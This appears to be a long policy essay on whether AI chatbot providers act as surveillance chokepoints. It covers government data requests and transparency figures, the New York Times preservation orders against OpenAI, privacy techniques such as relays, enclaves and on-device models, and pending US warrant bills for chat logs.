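A surveillance chokepoint is a company that holds so much information about so many people that one order to it can obtain what once took many separate searches. To learn about a tenant's asthma, her dispute with her landlord and her clinic appointment, investigators might once have had to search her home, question her friends and get records from her doctor. Much of that information may now be in her ChatGPT account.

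Political scientists use the word "chokepoint" differently. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied how states exploit international networks in which a few hubs handle much of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub may be able to see what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and to cut an adversary off, which they call the chokepoint effect. In these terms, a surveillance chokepoint mainly produces the panopticon effect. In their account, the United States and its allies could achieve both effects through the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. With the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for forcing them to cut off other countries.

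The companies also have some choice about how to respond to government requests. Rozenshtein (2018) argues in *Surveillance Intermediaries* that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook check surveillance because agencies depend on their cooperation. The companies have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and they do so by insisting on correct procedure, going to court and designing products that make surveillance harder. The Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (2018) describes them as having the power to decide how easily police can get the public's personal information.

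AI providers are uniquely powerful surveillance points only if a government can learn more from them, learn about more people, or face less resistance than it does with phone makers, search engines and social networks.

### Few companies and many users

OpenAI wrote in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. The web analytics firm Similarweb estimated in January 2026 that ChatGPT received about 65 percent of visits to chatbot websites and Google's Gemini about 21 percent. These estimates are nearly a year old and leave out mobile apps and the chatbots inside products such as WhatsApp, but they still suggest that orders to two Californian companies could reach most people who use a chatbot.

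ChatGPT's share had been about 87 percent a year earlier, so the market was becoming less concentrated. But much of the share it lost went to Google, which already held many of the same people's emails and searches. A user who switches from ChatGPT to Gemini may end up with more of her personal data held by one company.

The number of users alone does not make AI providers unusual. Meta's services had about 3.5 billion daily users in mid-2025, more than four times ChatGPT's weekly total.

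### What conversations and agents add

Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told a meeting that people sometimes tell chatbots more than they would type into a search engine (Abdalla, 2026, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*). Companies may also keep what their systems have inferred about a user. OpenAI's data on ChatGPT use are consistent with people telling chatbots more. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent of requests, while writing has fallen from 34 percent in July 2024 to 21 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Many requests for advice are about everyday matters such as dinner, but someone who wants useful advice has to explain her situation, which people rarely do when using a search engine.

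A conversation is still an imperfect record of someone's thoughts, because people test ideas they don't hold, write fiction and ask on behalf of friends. In the Palisades Fire case, thousands of exchanges with ChatGPT did not settle what the user meant by one question about a cigarette.

Agents change the comparison more because they collect information that the user never typed, but the effect differs by company. Google says the data Gemini collects includes the steps it takes to complete a task, information from connected apps, the user's Search and YouTube history, and the page she has open in Chrome. Google already had much of this, so Gemini mostly adds the user's reasons for seeking the information. OpenAI does not run a major email service, so a connected inbox can give it messages that investigators would otherwise have had to get from the user's email company.

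O'Shaughnessy cautioned that a government can get what an agent sees only if the company has kept the data and can link it to a particular user. Investigators can get much less from an agent that reads a thousand emails and records only the one it needed than from one that stores them all.

Supporters of the chokepoint argument also point out that software can search AI conversations by meaning, which makes a huge archive usable. The copyright case against OpenAI showed that a company can extract conversations in bulk. Tom's Guide's *20 million ChatGPT logs are to be shown in court* reported that the number of logs at issue was originally 120 million. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, but a criminal investigator would want those details.

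However, AI can search any text by meaning, not just chatbot conversations. Google could run a model over Gmail, and an intelligence agency could run one over messages it collected years ago. AI therefore makes every large archive of text more useful for surveillance, including those of companies that offer no chatbot.

### Government leverage outside the courts

A company that needs the government's permission or goodwill may be less willing to fight an order for its users' data. In June 2026, US officials showed how much pressure they could put on AI companies. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), relaying an Axios report, says that three days after Anthropic publicly launched a model called Fable 5, officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw it and the more powerful Mythos 5 or face licensing restrictions. A few hours later,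 the Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to comply. It said the letter did not specify the danger, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help with hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request (Bernama, *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request*, 2026). OpenAI said this should not become the long-term practice.

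In both disputes, officials wanted to control who could use the models, not to obtain user data. Neither company reported that officials had asked for anyone's conversations. The government's order to Anthropic cut foreigners off from an American service, which is an example of Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect. In 2019, they did not think the United States could do this with internet communications.

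The connection with surveillance is therefore indirect. A company waiting for officials to accept its next model has a reason not to annoy them by challenging a warrant, and the public would probably never learn that it had chosen not to. Other authorities also have leverage. Euronews' *US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT safety amid IPO push* (2026) reported that several states had demanded information from OpenAI while it was preparing to go public.

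There is no public evidence that an AI company has given up user data to win approval for a model or keep a contract. Anthropic was willing to oppose the government in court, suing when the Defense Department labeled it a supply-chain risk. The government also has this kind of leverage over older technology companies. Google has faced federal antitrust cases, and tariffs can greatly affect Apple's costs.

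### How many requests the companies receive

OpenAI received 37 government requests for user data in the first half of 2024 and 71 in the second. It received 309 in the second half of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026, about 21 times the number two years earlier. Anthropic received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 22 requests for data covering 63 accounts, and seven more to preserve data from 29 accounts. It had not published figures for 2026 when it updated its transparency page in late July.

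The older companies' totals are far larger. Apple received 32,240 requests about customer accounts in the second half of 2025 and gave governments content in response to 10,117 of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* counts 374,516 requests worldwide in the first half of 2025. Google received 216,787 in the second half of 2023, according to Statista's *Number of user data requests issued to Google*.

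The table below adjusts these totals for the size of each service. The user numbers come from the companies' public statements and are only roughly comparable, because some count people, others count devices, and they cover different periods.

| Company and period | Requests | Users | Requests per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 71 | 300 million a week | 0.2 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 309 | 800 million a week | 0.4 |
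| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 794 | At least 800 million a week | At most 1 |
| Apple, July–December 2025 | 32,240 | 2.5 billion active devices | 13 |
| Meta, January–June 2025 | 374,516 | 3.5 billion a day | 107 |
| Google, July–December 2023 | 216,787 | At least 2 billion | At most 108 |

Meta received roughly 100 times as many requests per user as OpenAI did in its busiest half-year. No reasonable adjustment to the user numbers would remove a difference that large.

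One likely reason is that police usually start with an account that somebody has complained about. A victim of fraud or threats on Instagram can give officers the offender's username. A chatbot conversation normally has no other human participant, so nobody outside the company sees it to report it. Investigators may also be used to asking Google and Meta. If habit is the main reason, the gap will shrink as detectives learn what chat logs contain, but much of it will remain if the lack of a complainant matters more.

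Most requests to OpenAI also don't seek the content that makes AI providers seem so powerful. In the first half of 2026, nearly four in five were for non-content data. Investigators mainly used OpenAI to find out who was behind an account, as they do with other online companies.

The growth in requests is harder to dismiss. From the second half of 2024 to the second half of 2025, requests to OpenAI more than quadrupled, but its users nearly tripled, so requests per user rose by only about 60 percent. In the next six months, total requests rose by another 157 percent, and ChatGPT's audience almost certainly did not grow that fast. If the number of users stayed the same and requests kept growing at that pace, OpenAI would reach Meta's rate in about two and a half years. Growth from such a small base seldom lasts that long, but Google's history suggests that it may not stop soon. Requests to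 Google rose from 45,550 in the second half of 2016 to 216,787 seven years later, although the company was already a familiar source of evidence in 2016.

### What the companies leave out of their totals

These totals count government requests but don't measure how much governments could learn from them. A warrant for three years of someone's conversations and a subpoena for a name each count as one request.

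A reverse warrant, which starts from a clue instead of a name, can involve even more people. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* say that its count of affected accounts may exclude those that a request identifies by "other criteria" instead of by name. A reverse warrant might therefore add one to the count of requests and nothing to the count of accounts, even if Google checked millions of users to answer it. OpenAI does not publish a separate total for reverse warrants.

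Companies must also report national security demands separately and in broad ranges. Apple received between 500 and 999 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in the second half of 2025, covering at least 77,500 accounts. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* lists fewer than 500 orders for the first half of that year, covering at least 33,500 accounts. A single intelligence order can evidently reach dozens or hundreds of people.

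All national security demands to OpenAI in the second half of 2025 covered fewer than 250 accounts. This is good evidence that the company's low public totals did not leave out a large intelligence program at the time. Google and Microsoft do not publish separate totals for Gemini and Copilot, so some of the largest AI providers could be receiving many demands for conversations without any outsider being able to tell.

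The totals also leave out conversations taken from a suspect's phone, data bought from brokers and OpenAI's own referrals to the police. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline, so it is impossible to tell whether referrals are rising.

Secrecy and delay make the published totals less useful as a warning. In the United States, 77.3 percent of the requests Meta received in the first half of 2025 came with an order not to tell the user. Meta then postponed its figures for the following six months, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If governments suddenly began demanding far more AI conversations, the public might not see the increase in the figures for a year.

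### Phones, search engines and cloud storage

Technology companies were routine sources of evidence long before chatbots. Fang (2024), in *Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, describes how often investigators ask them about the identities, communications and conduct of suspects and victims. In IT Security Guru's *Big Tech, Big Exposure* (2026), the privacy company Proton estimated that Google, Apple and Meta disclosed data from more than 200,000 US accounts in the first half of 2025. Proton sells encrypted services and benefits from worry about such disclosures, but it based its estimate on the companies' own reports. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from about 390 accounts worldwide.

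Most people's Google or Apple accounts probably still contain more than their ChatGPT accounts. They may include years of email, photographs, contacts and calendar entries, and a phone backup can contain messages from many other apps. If police could send only one warrant in an ordinary robbery case, they would usually do better to send it to Google or Apple. An AI provider is the better choice when the investigation depends on what someone knew, wanted or planned, as in a fraud case where the defendant claims to have made an honest mistake.

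AI records therefore supplement the older archives, which often lack a person's explanation of events. AI records may matter most at companies that hold both kinds of record. If Google has the tenant's searches, emails and appointments as well as her conversation with Gemini about why she is worried, one warrant could obtain them all.

### Open models and the power to refuse

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken the claim that a few companies must hold everyone's conversations. Someone who runs one on her own computer leaves no chat log with an AI provider. But many people use these models through a website, and the company operating the site can keep logs just as OpenAI does. Open models prevent logs from being concentrated in a few companies only to the extent that people run the models on their own machines or spread out among many hosts.

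Spreading users among small companies might also make surveillance easier in one respect. A large company can employ lawyers to read every demand and challenge the worst ones in court. Apple challenged or rejected 4,258 of its 32,240 account requests in the second half of 2025, about one in eight. Microsoft rejected about a fifth of law enforcement requests concerning consumers. A start-up with ten employees might comply because it doesn't know it can object or can't afford to.

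AI providers have shown some willingness to resist demands for user data. OpenAI did not disclose data for every request it received in the second half of 2025, though it does not say how many of the rest it refused and how many sought data it did not have. OpenAI also fought The New York Times's demand for 20 million conversations in a lawsuit, but it lost, and as the defendant it had its own reasons to withhold evidence.

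The best way for a company to protect users from government requests is to avoid holding their data, but AI companies may have less reason than Apple to do this. Apple tells governments that it has no data to provide in response to geofence requests. Participants in the meeting that Abdalla described noted that AI companies keep conversations to improve accuracy, personalize their products and detect abuse. A chatbot that remembers the tenant's asthma is more useful to her and gives her a reason to stay with the company, but the company then has a record that police can request.

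Government access also depends on where the data are stored and which government controls the company. In the second half of 2025, Apple supplied content in response to 293 of 441 account requests from mainland China, where a local partner runs its cloud storage, but for only two of 3,121 requests from Germany. Lawyers in California can do little to resist a government with direct authority over the servers. Farrell and Newman's theory predicts this pattern and suggests that Americans' conversations with a US company are more exposed to their own government than to any other.

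### Whether people censor themselves

Surveillance can change people's behavior even if the government never asks for their particular records. The best evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency while working as a contractor. The documents showed that the agency was collecting data from major American internet companies.

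In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Visits had been rising, but they fell abruptly after the 2013 Snowden revelations and then kept declining. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 Google search terms in 11 countries and found that people became less likely to search for terms that might get them in trouble with the US government. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so at least some of the people who stopped were probably trying to avoid suspicion.

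These studies cannot show why any individual stopped searching, and interest in a subject can change with the news. Both compared sensitive subjects with less sensitive ones, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Surveys ask about motives directly, and in a 2013 survey by the writers' group PEN America, 16 percent of American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. PEN campaigns against such surveillance, and writers worried about it may have been more likely to reply.

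Other evidence suggests that most people soon carry on as before. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015) found that Snowden's revelations produced only a limited and brief rise in public interest in privacy. This is compatible with the other findings, because people can keep using Google for nearly everything while avoiding a few subjects they consider dangerous.

No comparable study of chatbot users is known. ChatGPT's growth and the large share of requests for practical advice make it unlikely that people are turning away from chatbots in general, but they don't measure the questions people decided not to ask. A user might discuss her lease and her asthma freely and still avoid mentioning an abortion or her immigration status. OpenAI could use its own records to compare how often people raised such subjects before and after a widely reported event, such as the arrest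 of the Florida woman whose conversation with Claude had led Anthropic to contact the police.

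## Technical ways to leave less for an order to reach

A company under a court order can produce only the data it holds and can read. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. According to a footnote in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie* opinion, Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for this data. Police who suspect a particular person can still get a warrant for that person's phone, but they can no longer find out from Google who was near a credit union at a certain time, because that search required everyone's location records to be in one place.

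Proton VPN, which hides customers' IP addresses by sending their traffic through its own servers, also limits what it can disclose by keeping little data. In the first half of 2026 it received 47 orders, approved by Swiss authorities, to identify who had been connected to a particular server at a particular time. CyberInsider reported that Proton had nothing to produce because it keeps no connection logs, which an outside auditor had confirmed in May. But an order can also require a company to start collecting data. In 2021 Swiss authorities required Proton's email service to log the IP address of a French climate activist, which it did not normally do.

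A chatbot is harder to build this way than a VPN, because the model has to read the prompt and many users want it to remember earlier ones. The main options below are in rough order from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What an order to the provider can still reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention, temporary chats | Anything not yet erased, or kept under a preservation order | No lasting history |
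| Zero-retention contract | Account records, and future prompts if a court can make the company record them | Mostly for businesses |
| Separating identity from prompts | Stored prompts without names, unless the text identifies the user | Harder to bill users and ban abusers |
| Confidential computing | Account records and times of use | Slower, and relies on chips with known weaknesses |
| Computing on encrypted data | Account records, times of use and unreadable text | Far too slow for large models |
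| Model on the user's own device | No conversations | Weaker models or expensive hardware |

### Deletion and the New York Times case

A short retention period limits how far back an order can reach. If the tenant has used ChatGPT every day for three years and deleted nothing, a warrant for her history could cover about 1,095 days of conversations. If she had used only temporary chats, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days, it would cover about 30 days. This protection disappears if the provider has to stop deleting. An investigator can require that for one account with a preservation request, and in 2025 a federal judge ordered it for most of ChatGPT's users.

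Magistrate Judge Ona Wang oversaw the exchange of evidence in the copyright suits that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. In January 2025 she refused to make the company keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do this without a court order. On May 13, in her *Order* (Wang, 2025), she told the company to keep all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or privacy law required it.

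According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts and most software developers who used the company's models. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts.

Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, tried to intervene after learning from an online forum that OpenAI was keeping chats he had deleted. He called Wang's order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". As Belanger (2025) reported in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*, Wang rejected the description and wrote, "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." She was right about the purpose of her order, but it also left conversations on OpenAI's servers that police might be able to get with a warrant. OpenAI promised to use them only to meet legal obligations, which include answering a valid warrant.

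The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, which dates from April to September 2025, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had named. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American deleted in June 2025, but should not have one if the user was in France.

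The publishers also wanted to read conversations. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the 20 million logs that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce dated from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. Deletion therefore protected users from that demand. The firm said it was unclear how thoroughly OpenAI had removed identifying details from the logs it had to produce.

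In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), OpenAI called producing the sample of 20 million conversations one of the largest transfers of private information a federal trial court had ever ordered. It said the publishers conceded that at most 0.006 percent of the sample, or about 1,200 conversations, might help their case. Wang rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations and produce only those, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. By then the publishers were also asking for deleted chats, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

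OpenAI had first delivered the 20 million logs in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, nearly 1,000 per conversation, and Wang called the result unusable. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had also kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because of those deletions. If they are right, OpenAI could not be relied on either to delete chats as it had promised users or to preserve them as the court had ordered.

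The motion also accuses OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search conversations for particular text. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had no system for searching a large set of logs this way. The publishers say testimony from its own witness in April 2026 showed that it had already run such searches. This ability also matters outside copyright law, because police can identify an unknown user from a prompt only if the provider can search its logs for that prompt.

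### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider processes the prompt, returns the answer and never logs either. OpenAI offers this to some business customers who build products on its models. The 2025 order did not affect these customers because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

But the provider's servers still read every prompt, so a court with the power to order live monitoring might be able to make the company start recording. The customer may also keep its own copy. If a clinic's app sends the tenant's symptoms to OpenAI under such a contract and saves the conversation on the clinic's computers, police can seek that copy from the clinic.

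### Separating the user from the prompt

Another approach lets the provider read a prompt without learning who sent it. The user's device encrypts the prompt and sends it through a relay run by another company, which can see the user's IP address but can't read the prompt. The relay forwards the prompt to the provider, which decrypts it and sees only the relay's address.

The provider still needs to know that the sender is allowed to use the service, so it can issue anonymous tokens when the user signs in, using blind signatures. The device disguises each token's serial number, the provider signs the disguised token, and the device removes the disguise without invalidating the signature. When the device sends the token with a prompt, the provider can recognize its signature but cannot tell whose token it was. Google uses both relays and tokens in Private AI Compute, its system for processing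 sensitive requests, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* describes OpenPCC, an open-source framework that also uses a third-party relay.

If such a provider kept prompts, a warrant naming the tenant's account would not help the provider find her prompts. With a warrant like the one in Maine, investigators might obtain the Sherlock Holmes prompt but no account linked to it. This protection fails if the text itself identifies the user, as the tenant's lease does. If the relay and the provider both kept logs, an order to both might also let investigators match their records by time. NCC Group, a security firm that examined Google's system, found that timing differences in the relay could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because so many people's traffic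 passes through at once.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary end-to-end encryption keeps WhatsApp messages private from the company because its servers only carry them from one person to another. In a chatbot conversation, the company's server is the recipient, so encrypting messages in transit keeps out eavesdroppers but not the provider. A provider can encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds, as Proton does for its chatbot Lumo, but the server must still read each new prompt. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the company faced this difficulty when it wanted AI to summarize WhatsApp messages without Meta being able to read them.

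Confidential computing processes the prompt in a sealed part of the server, called an enclave, which even the server's operator should not be able to read. A typical exchange works like this:

1. The chip loads the AI software into the enclave and encrypts the enclave's memory.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software, which changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the hash, together with a new encryption key from the enclave, using a secret key built into the hardware.
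3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. This check is remote attestation. If it fails, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it.
5. The enclave runs the model, encrypts the answer for the phone and erases the conversation.

Biderman, Narayan and Ré built a chat system of this kind on Nvidia's H100 chips (*Mind the Trust Gap*, 2025). It also gives every message a number that works only once, so an attacker cannot copy an old message and resend it.

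Several companies now offer versions of this design. Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute software in a public log. Google uses its own AI chips and says that only attested software runs on the protected machines and that administrators cannot get into them. Meta launched Incognito Chat on WhatsApp in May 2026, and its *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that even the company cannot see the conversations, which disappear by default. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, publishes its source code, but Heise online's *Confer* notes that the service does not disclose which AI model it uses.

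An order can still cover records kept outside the enclave. According to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026), WhatsApp can see that someone opened Incognito Chat but not what they wrote. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026), Bednar gives the example of the AI service Venice, which must check that a customer has access, count how much they use and send the request to the right machine. A prompt could leak at any of these points unless the protection covers the whole route. If the model searches the web, the search terms also leave the enclave.

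Attestation also proves only which program is running, not that the program is harmless. A government could try to make the company install a version that copies prompts for the police, perhaps with a notice like the one Britain gave Apple. This would be hard to hide if phones accepted only software listed in a public log and outsiders could inspect the code. If outsiders could see only the code's hash, they would know that the software had changed but not why. Three months after Incognito Chat launched, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still listed questions about how to verify Meta's claims.

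The slowdown is tolerable. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* found that a simple setup took 1.87 times as long because of the extra encryption between processors. An answer that normally takes five seconds would take a little over nine.

### Weaknesses in the hardware and the traffic

Confidential computing depends on the security of the chips it runs on. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports the technology, describes a record of vulnerabilities that grows every year and an attestation system that does not work at scale. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to certain servers could extract the keys that prove a machine is genuine, using fairly cheap equipment. An attacker with such a key could make an unprotected machine pass the phone's check.

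Chipmakers generally do not promise to stop attacks by people with physical access to the hardware. This is a serious gap when the adversary may be the state, because an AI provider can open its own servers and officers with a warrant can enter a data center. Apple tries to limit this risk by making it hard to route a particular user's requests to a chosen machine, so an attacker might have to compromise many machines to capture one person's prompts. An ordinary detective is unlikely to attempt this, but an intelligence agency might.

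A government could also approach the chip's manufacturer. InfoQ (2025) quotes an online commenter who warns that the manufacturer holds the keys and might share access if compelled. No such case is publicly known, but the user has to trust the manufacturer as well as the AI company.

Even perfect encryption doesn't hide a message's size or timing. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, and the pattern of those pieces varies with the subject. In 2025 Microsoft researchers trained software to pick out encrypted conversations about money laundering from others, and it did so with high accuracy for most of the 28 models they tested. OpenAI, Microsoft and others responded by adding random padding, which makes the pattern less informative.

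Anyone who can watch the connection, including an internet provider acting under a court order, could use this method without involving the AI company. Investigators might argue that sizes and times are non-content, so a pen register order is enough to collect them. A user could reply that investigators are collecting them precisely to learn what the conversation is about.

### Computing on encrypted data

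Homomorphic encryption would let a server answer a prompt without decrypting it anywhere, even in an enclave. In a toy example, the tenant wants a server to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. She adds a secret 40 to the first and a secret 60 to the second, and sends 45 and 67. The server returns 112, and she subtracts 40 and 60 to get 12.

Real schemes use much stronger encryption and support multiplication as well. If Enc means encrypting and Dec means decrypting, they satisfy

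Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b  
Dec(Enc(a) ⊗ Enc(b)) = a × b

where ⊕ and ⊗ are operations that the server performs on the encrypted numbers. A language model's work consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so in principle a server could run a whole model this way. The computer scientist Craig Gentry published the first scheme that allowed unlimited calculations in 2009.

An order to the provider would then produce only unreadable text, because only the user holds the key. But the server would have to compute on encrypted numbers, which are much larger than ordinary ones, and regularly clean up the small random error that each operation adds. Some of the model's operations would also have to be approximated. Biderman and colleagues write that existing privacy techniques either reduce the quality of the answers or are several orders of magnitude slower. If answers took 1,000 times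 as long, a five-second answer would take about 83 minutes.

### Models on the user's own device

Running a model on one's own computer or phone gives the most complete protection against an order to an AI provider, because the provider never receives the prompts. Police can still seize the device, though they generally need a warrant. They may also find the conversations in an online backup if the owner has turned one on.

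The main limit on running a model locally is memory. If each of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up half a byte, a model with eight billion parameters needs about four gigabytes and can run on many laptops. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, more than an ordinary laptop has. The user therefore has to accept a weaker model or buy expensive equipment.

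A local model also does less to protect the user of an agent. If the tenant's own computer booked her doctor's appointment, OpenAI would have no record of it, but the clinic and the card issuer would still have theirs.

### The conflict with detecting misuse

A provider that cannot read conversations cannot report dangerous ones. OpenAI's employees could debate whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter only because they could see what she had written. US law allows providers to give up this access, since they have no duty to search for child abuse material.

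The model can still refuse harmful requests, whether it runs on a provider's server, in an enclave or on a phone. But its refusals alert nobody, even when there are many. A system that keeps no record of conversations also cannot detect someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions.

One compromise is to keep the result of a safety check and discard the text. Anthropic does this for some business customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI may also keep suspected child abuse images for human review, even under such an agreement. An order can then reach the flags and any flagged material the provider kept, but not other conversations.

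Anthropic has also built a system called Clio that summarizes conversations in groups, so staff can spot patterns of misuse without reading individual chats. The company still holds the conversations, so Clio does not protect them from warrants.

A provider could instead run the safety check inside the enclave and release only the conversations that the check flagged. If the provider published the software, outsiders could verify what would trigger a release. Governments might press the provider to add other triggers, such as plans for a protest. Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it proposed that iPhones compare photos with known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Apple could have examined the matching photos only after an account had about 30 of them. Critics warned that a government could demand that Apple add other images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan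 in 2022. A check for dangerous conversations would be easier to expand, because deciding what counts as dangerous takes more judgment than matching a known picture.

A provider could design anonymous tokens that let it block an abusive user without learning who the person is. This remedy is more limited because it would stop the chatbot from helping the user further but would not help police identify them.

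Meta offers Incognito Chat alongside its ordinary chatbot, so users can choose whether Meta is able to read their conversations. The unreadable version is available both to a person planning an attack and to someone seeking help with violent thoughts.

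## Legal safeguards and proposals for new ones

Congress could require a warrant for chat logs with a short statute. Users would then no longer depend on unsettled arguments about the third-party doctrine or about whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. Several bills introduced in 2026 would do this or close other gaps, but none is known to have become law. Some states already hold their own police to stricter rules, and their experience gives some idea of how well the federal proposals might work.

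### A warrant rule that names chatbots

The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, the most detailed proposal before the U.S. Congress, would add "search query records" to the material for which the Stored Communications Act requires a warrant. These records include any query or instruction that a user submits to an online service, including a "chat bot", and the service's response. According to a summary from Senator Mike Lee's office (2026), other sections would require a warrant for stored communications generally and extend the Stored Communications Act's procedures to ordinary websites and apps. A court would then have little reason to exempt ChatGPT on the grounds that it resembles neither an email service nor a storage company.

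The bill doesn't mention AI agents, but it would cover much of an agent log. The tenant's instruction to book a doctor's appointment is a search query record, and a list of the websites her dot opened would probably count as a "web browsing record". The government would need a warrant for either kind of record. The bill is less clear about queries the dot writes itself, such as a search of her email for "inhaler". The definition refers to instructions from a "customer, subscriber, user, or device", and a prosecutor could argue that software running on OpenAI's computers is none of these. Congress could remove the doubt by adding software that acts for a user to that list.

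Senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee, Elizabeth Warren and Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill as S. 4082 on March 12, 2026. Representative Warren Davidson and three Democrats introduced H.R. 7901 in the House the same day. Both bills went to committee, and no vote on either has been reported. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, supports the proposal. The proposal would also renew Section 702 until April 2030 with new restrictions, and its prospects depend largely on the dispute over that renewal. Reader Supported News' *US Lawmakers Move to Kill the FBI's Warrantless Wiretap Access* reports that the Trump administration and Senator Tom Cotton wanted Section 702 renewed with no changes.

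The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026) is stricter and would require the government to get a warrant under section 2518, the Wiretap Act's demanding standard for live interception, before compelling a provider to produce chat logs. Investigators could reasonably object that they need only an ordinary warrant for the same suspect's email, and that rules written for live monitoring are hard to apply to a year-old conversation.

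One justification for the stricter wiretap rules is that a wiretap records everyone the suspect calls. That reasoning is weak for a chatbot conversation, which usually has only one human participant, and stronger for an agent log full of other people's messages.

Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the bill, H.R. 9619, on July 9, 2026, and it is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It follows a model bill, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), written for three consumer and privacy groups. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026), more than 70 organizations supported the model, and legislators had introduced it in seven states.

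The bill would also ban advertising based on chat logs and require consent for training, which would weaken the argument from *Snap* that a provider's own use of conversations removes the Stored Communications Act's protection. But it would forbid providers to describe chats as confidential. That makes sense for a chatbot posing as a therapist, but read literally, the ban could stop WhatsApp from truthfully advertising a chat as confidential when Meta cannot read it.

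Law enforcement agencies usually object to warrant rules on the grounds that investigators need records before they have probable cause. Neither bill would stop investigators from using a subpoena to get the name behind a known account. Federal agents generally get warrants for conversations already, so an ordinary warrant rule would place little extra burden on them. The rule would matter most when a company discloses conversations in response to something less than a warrant, as SpaceXSI's policy appears to allow.

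### California's law as a test

Since 2016, California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA) has generally required state and local police to get a warrant before compelling a company to produce electronic communications or data about those communications. The data covered includes IP addresses, which federal law lets investigators get with a subpoena. CalECPA applies to services that store such information, so ChatGPT fits its wording more easily than the wording of the 1986 federal Act.

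| | CalECPA | Government Surveillance Reform Act | People-First Chatbot Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In committee | In committee |
| To get prompts and answers | Warrant | Warrant | Wiretap-type warrant |
| To learn a user's name | Subpoena can be enough | Subpoena, if agents already have an address or account identifier | No new rule |
| If officers break the rule | Defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence | No general exclusion rule | Users can sue |

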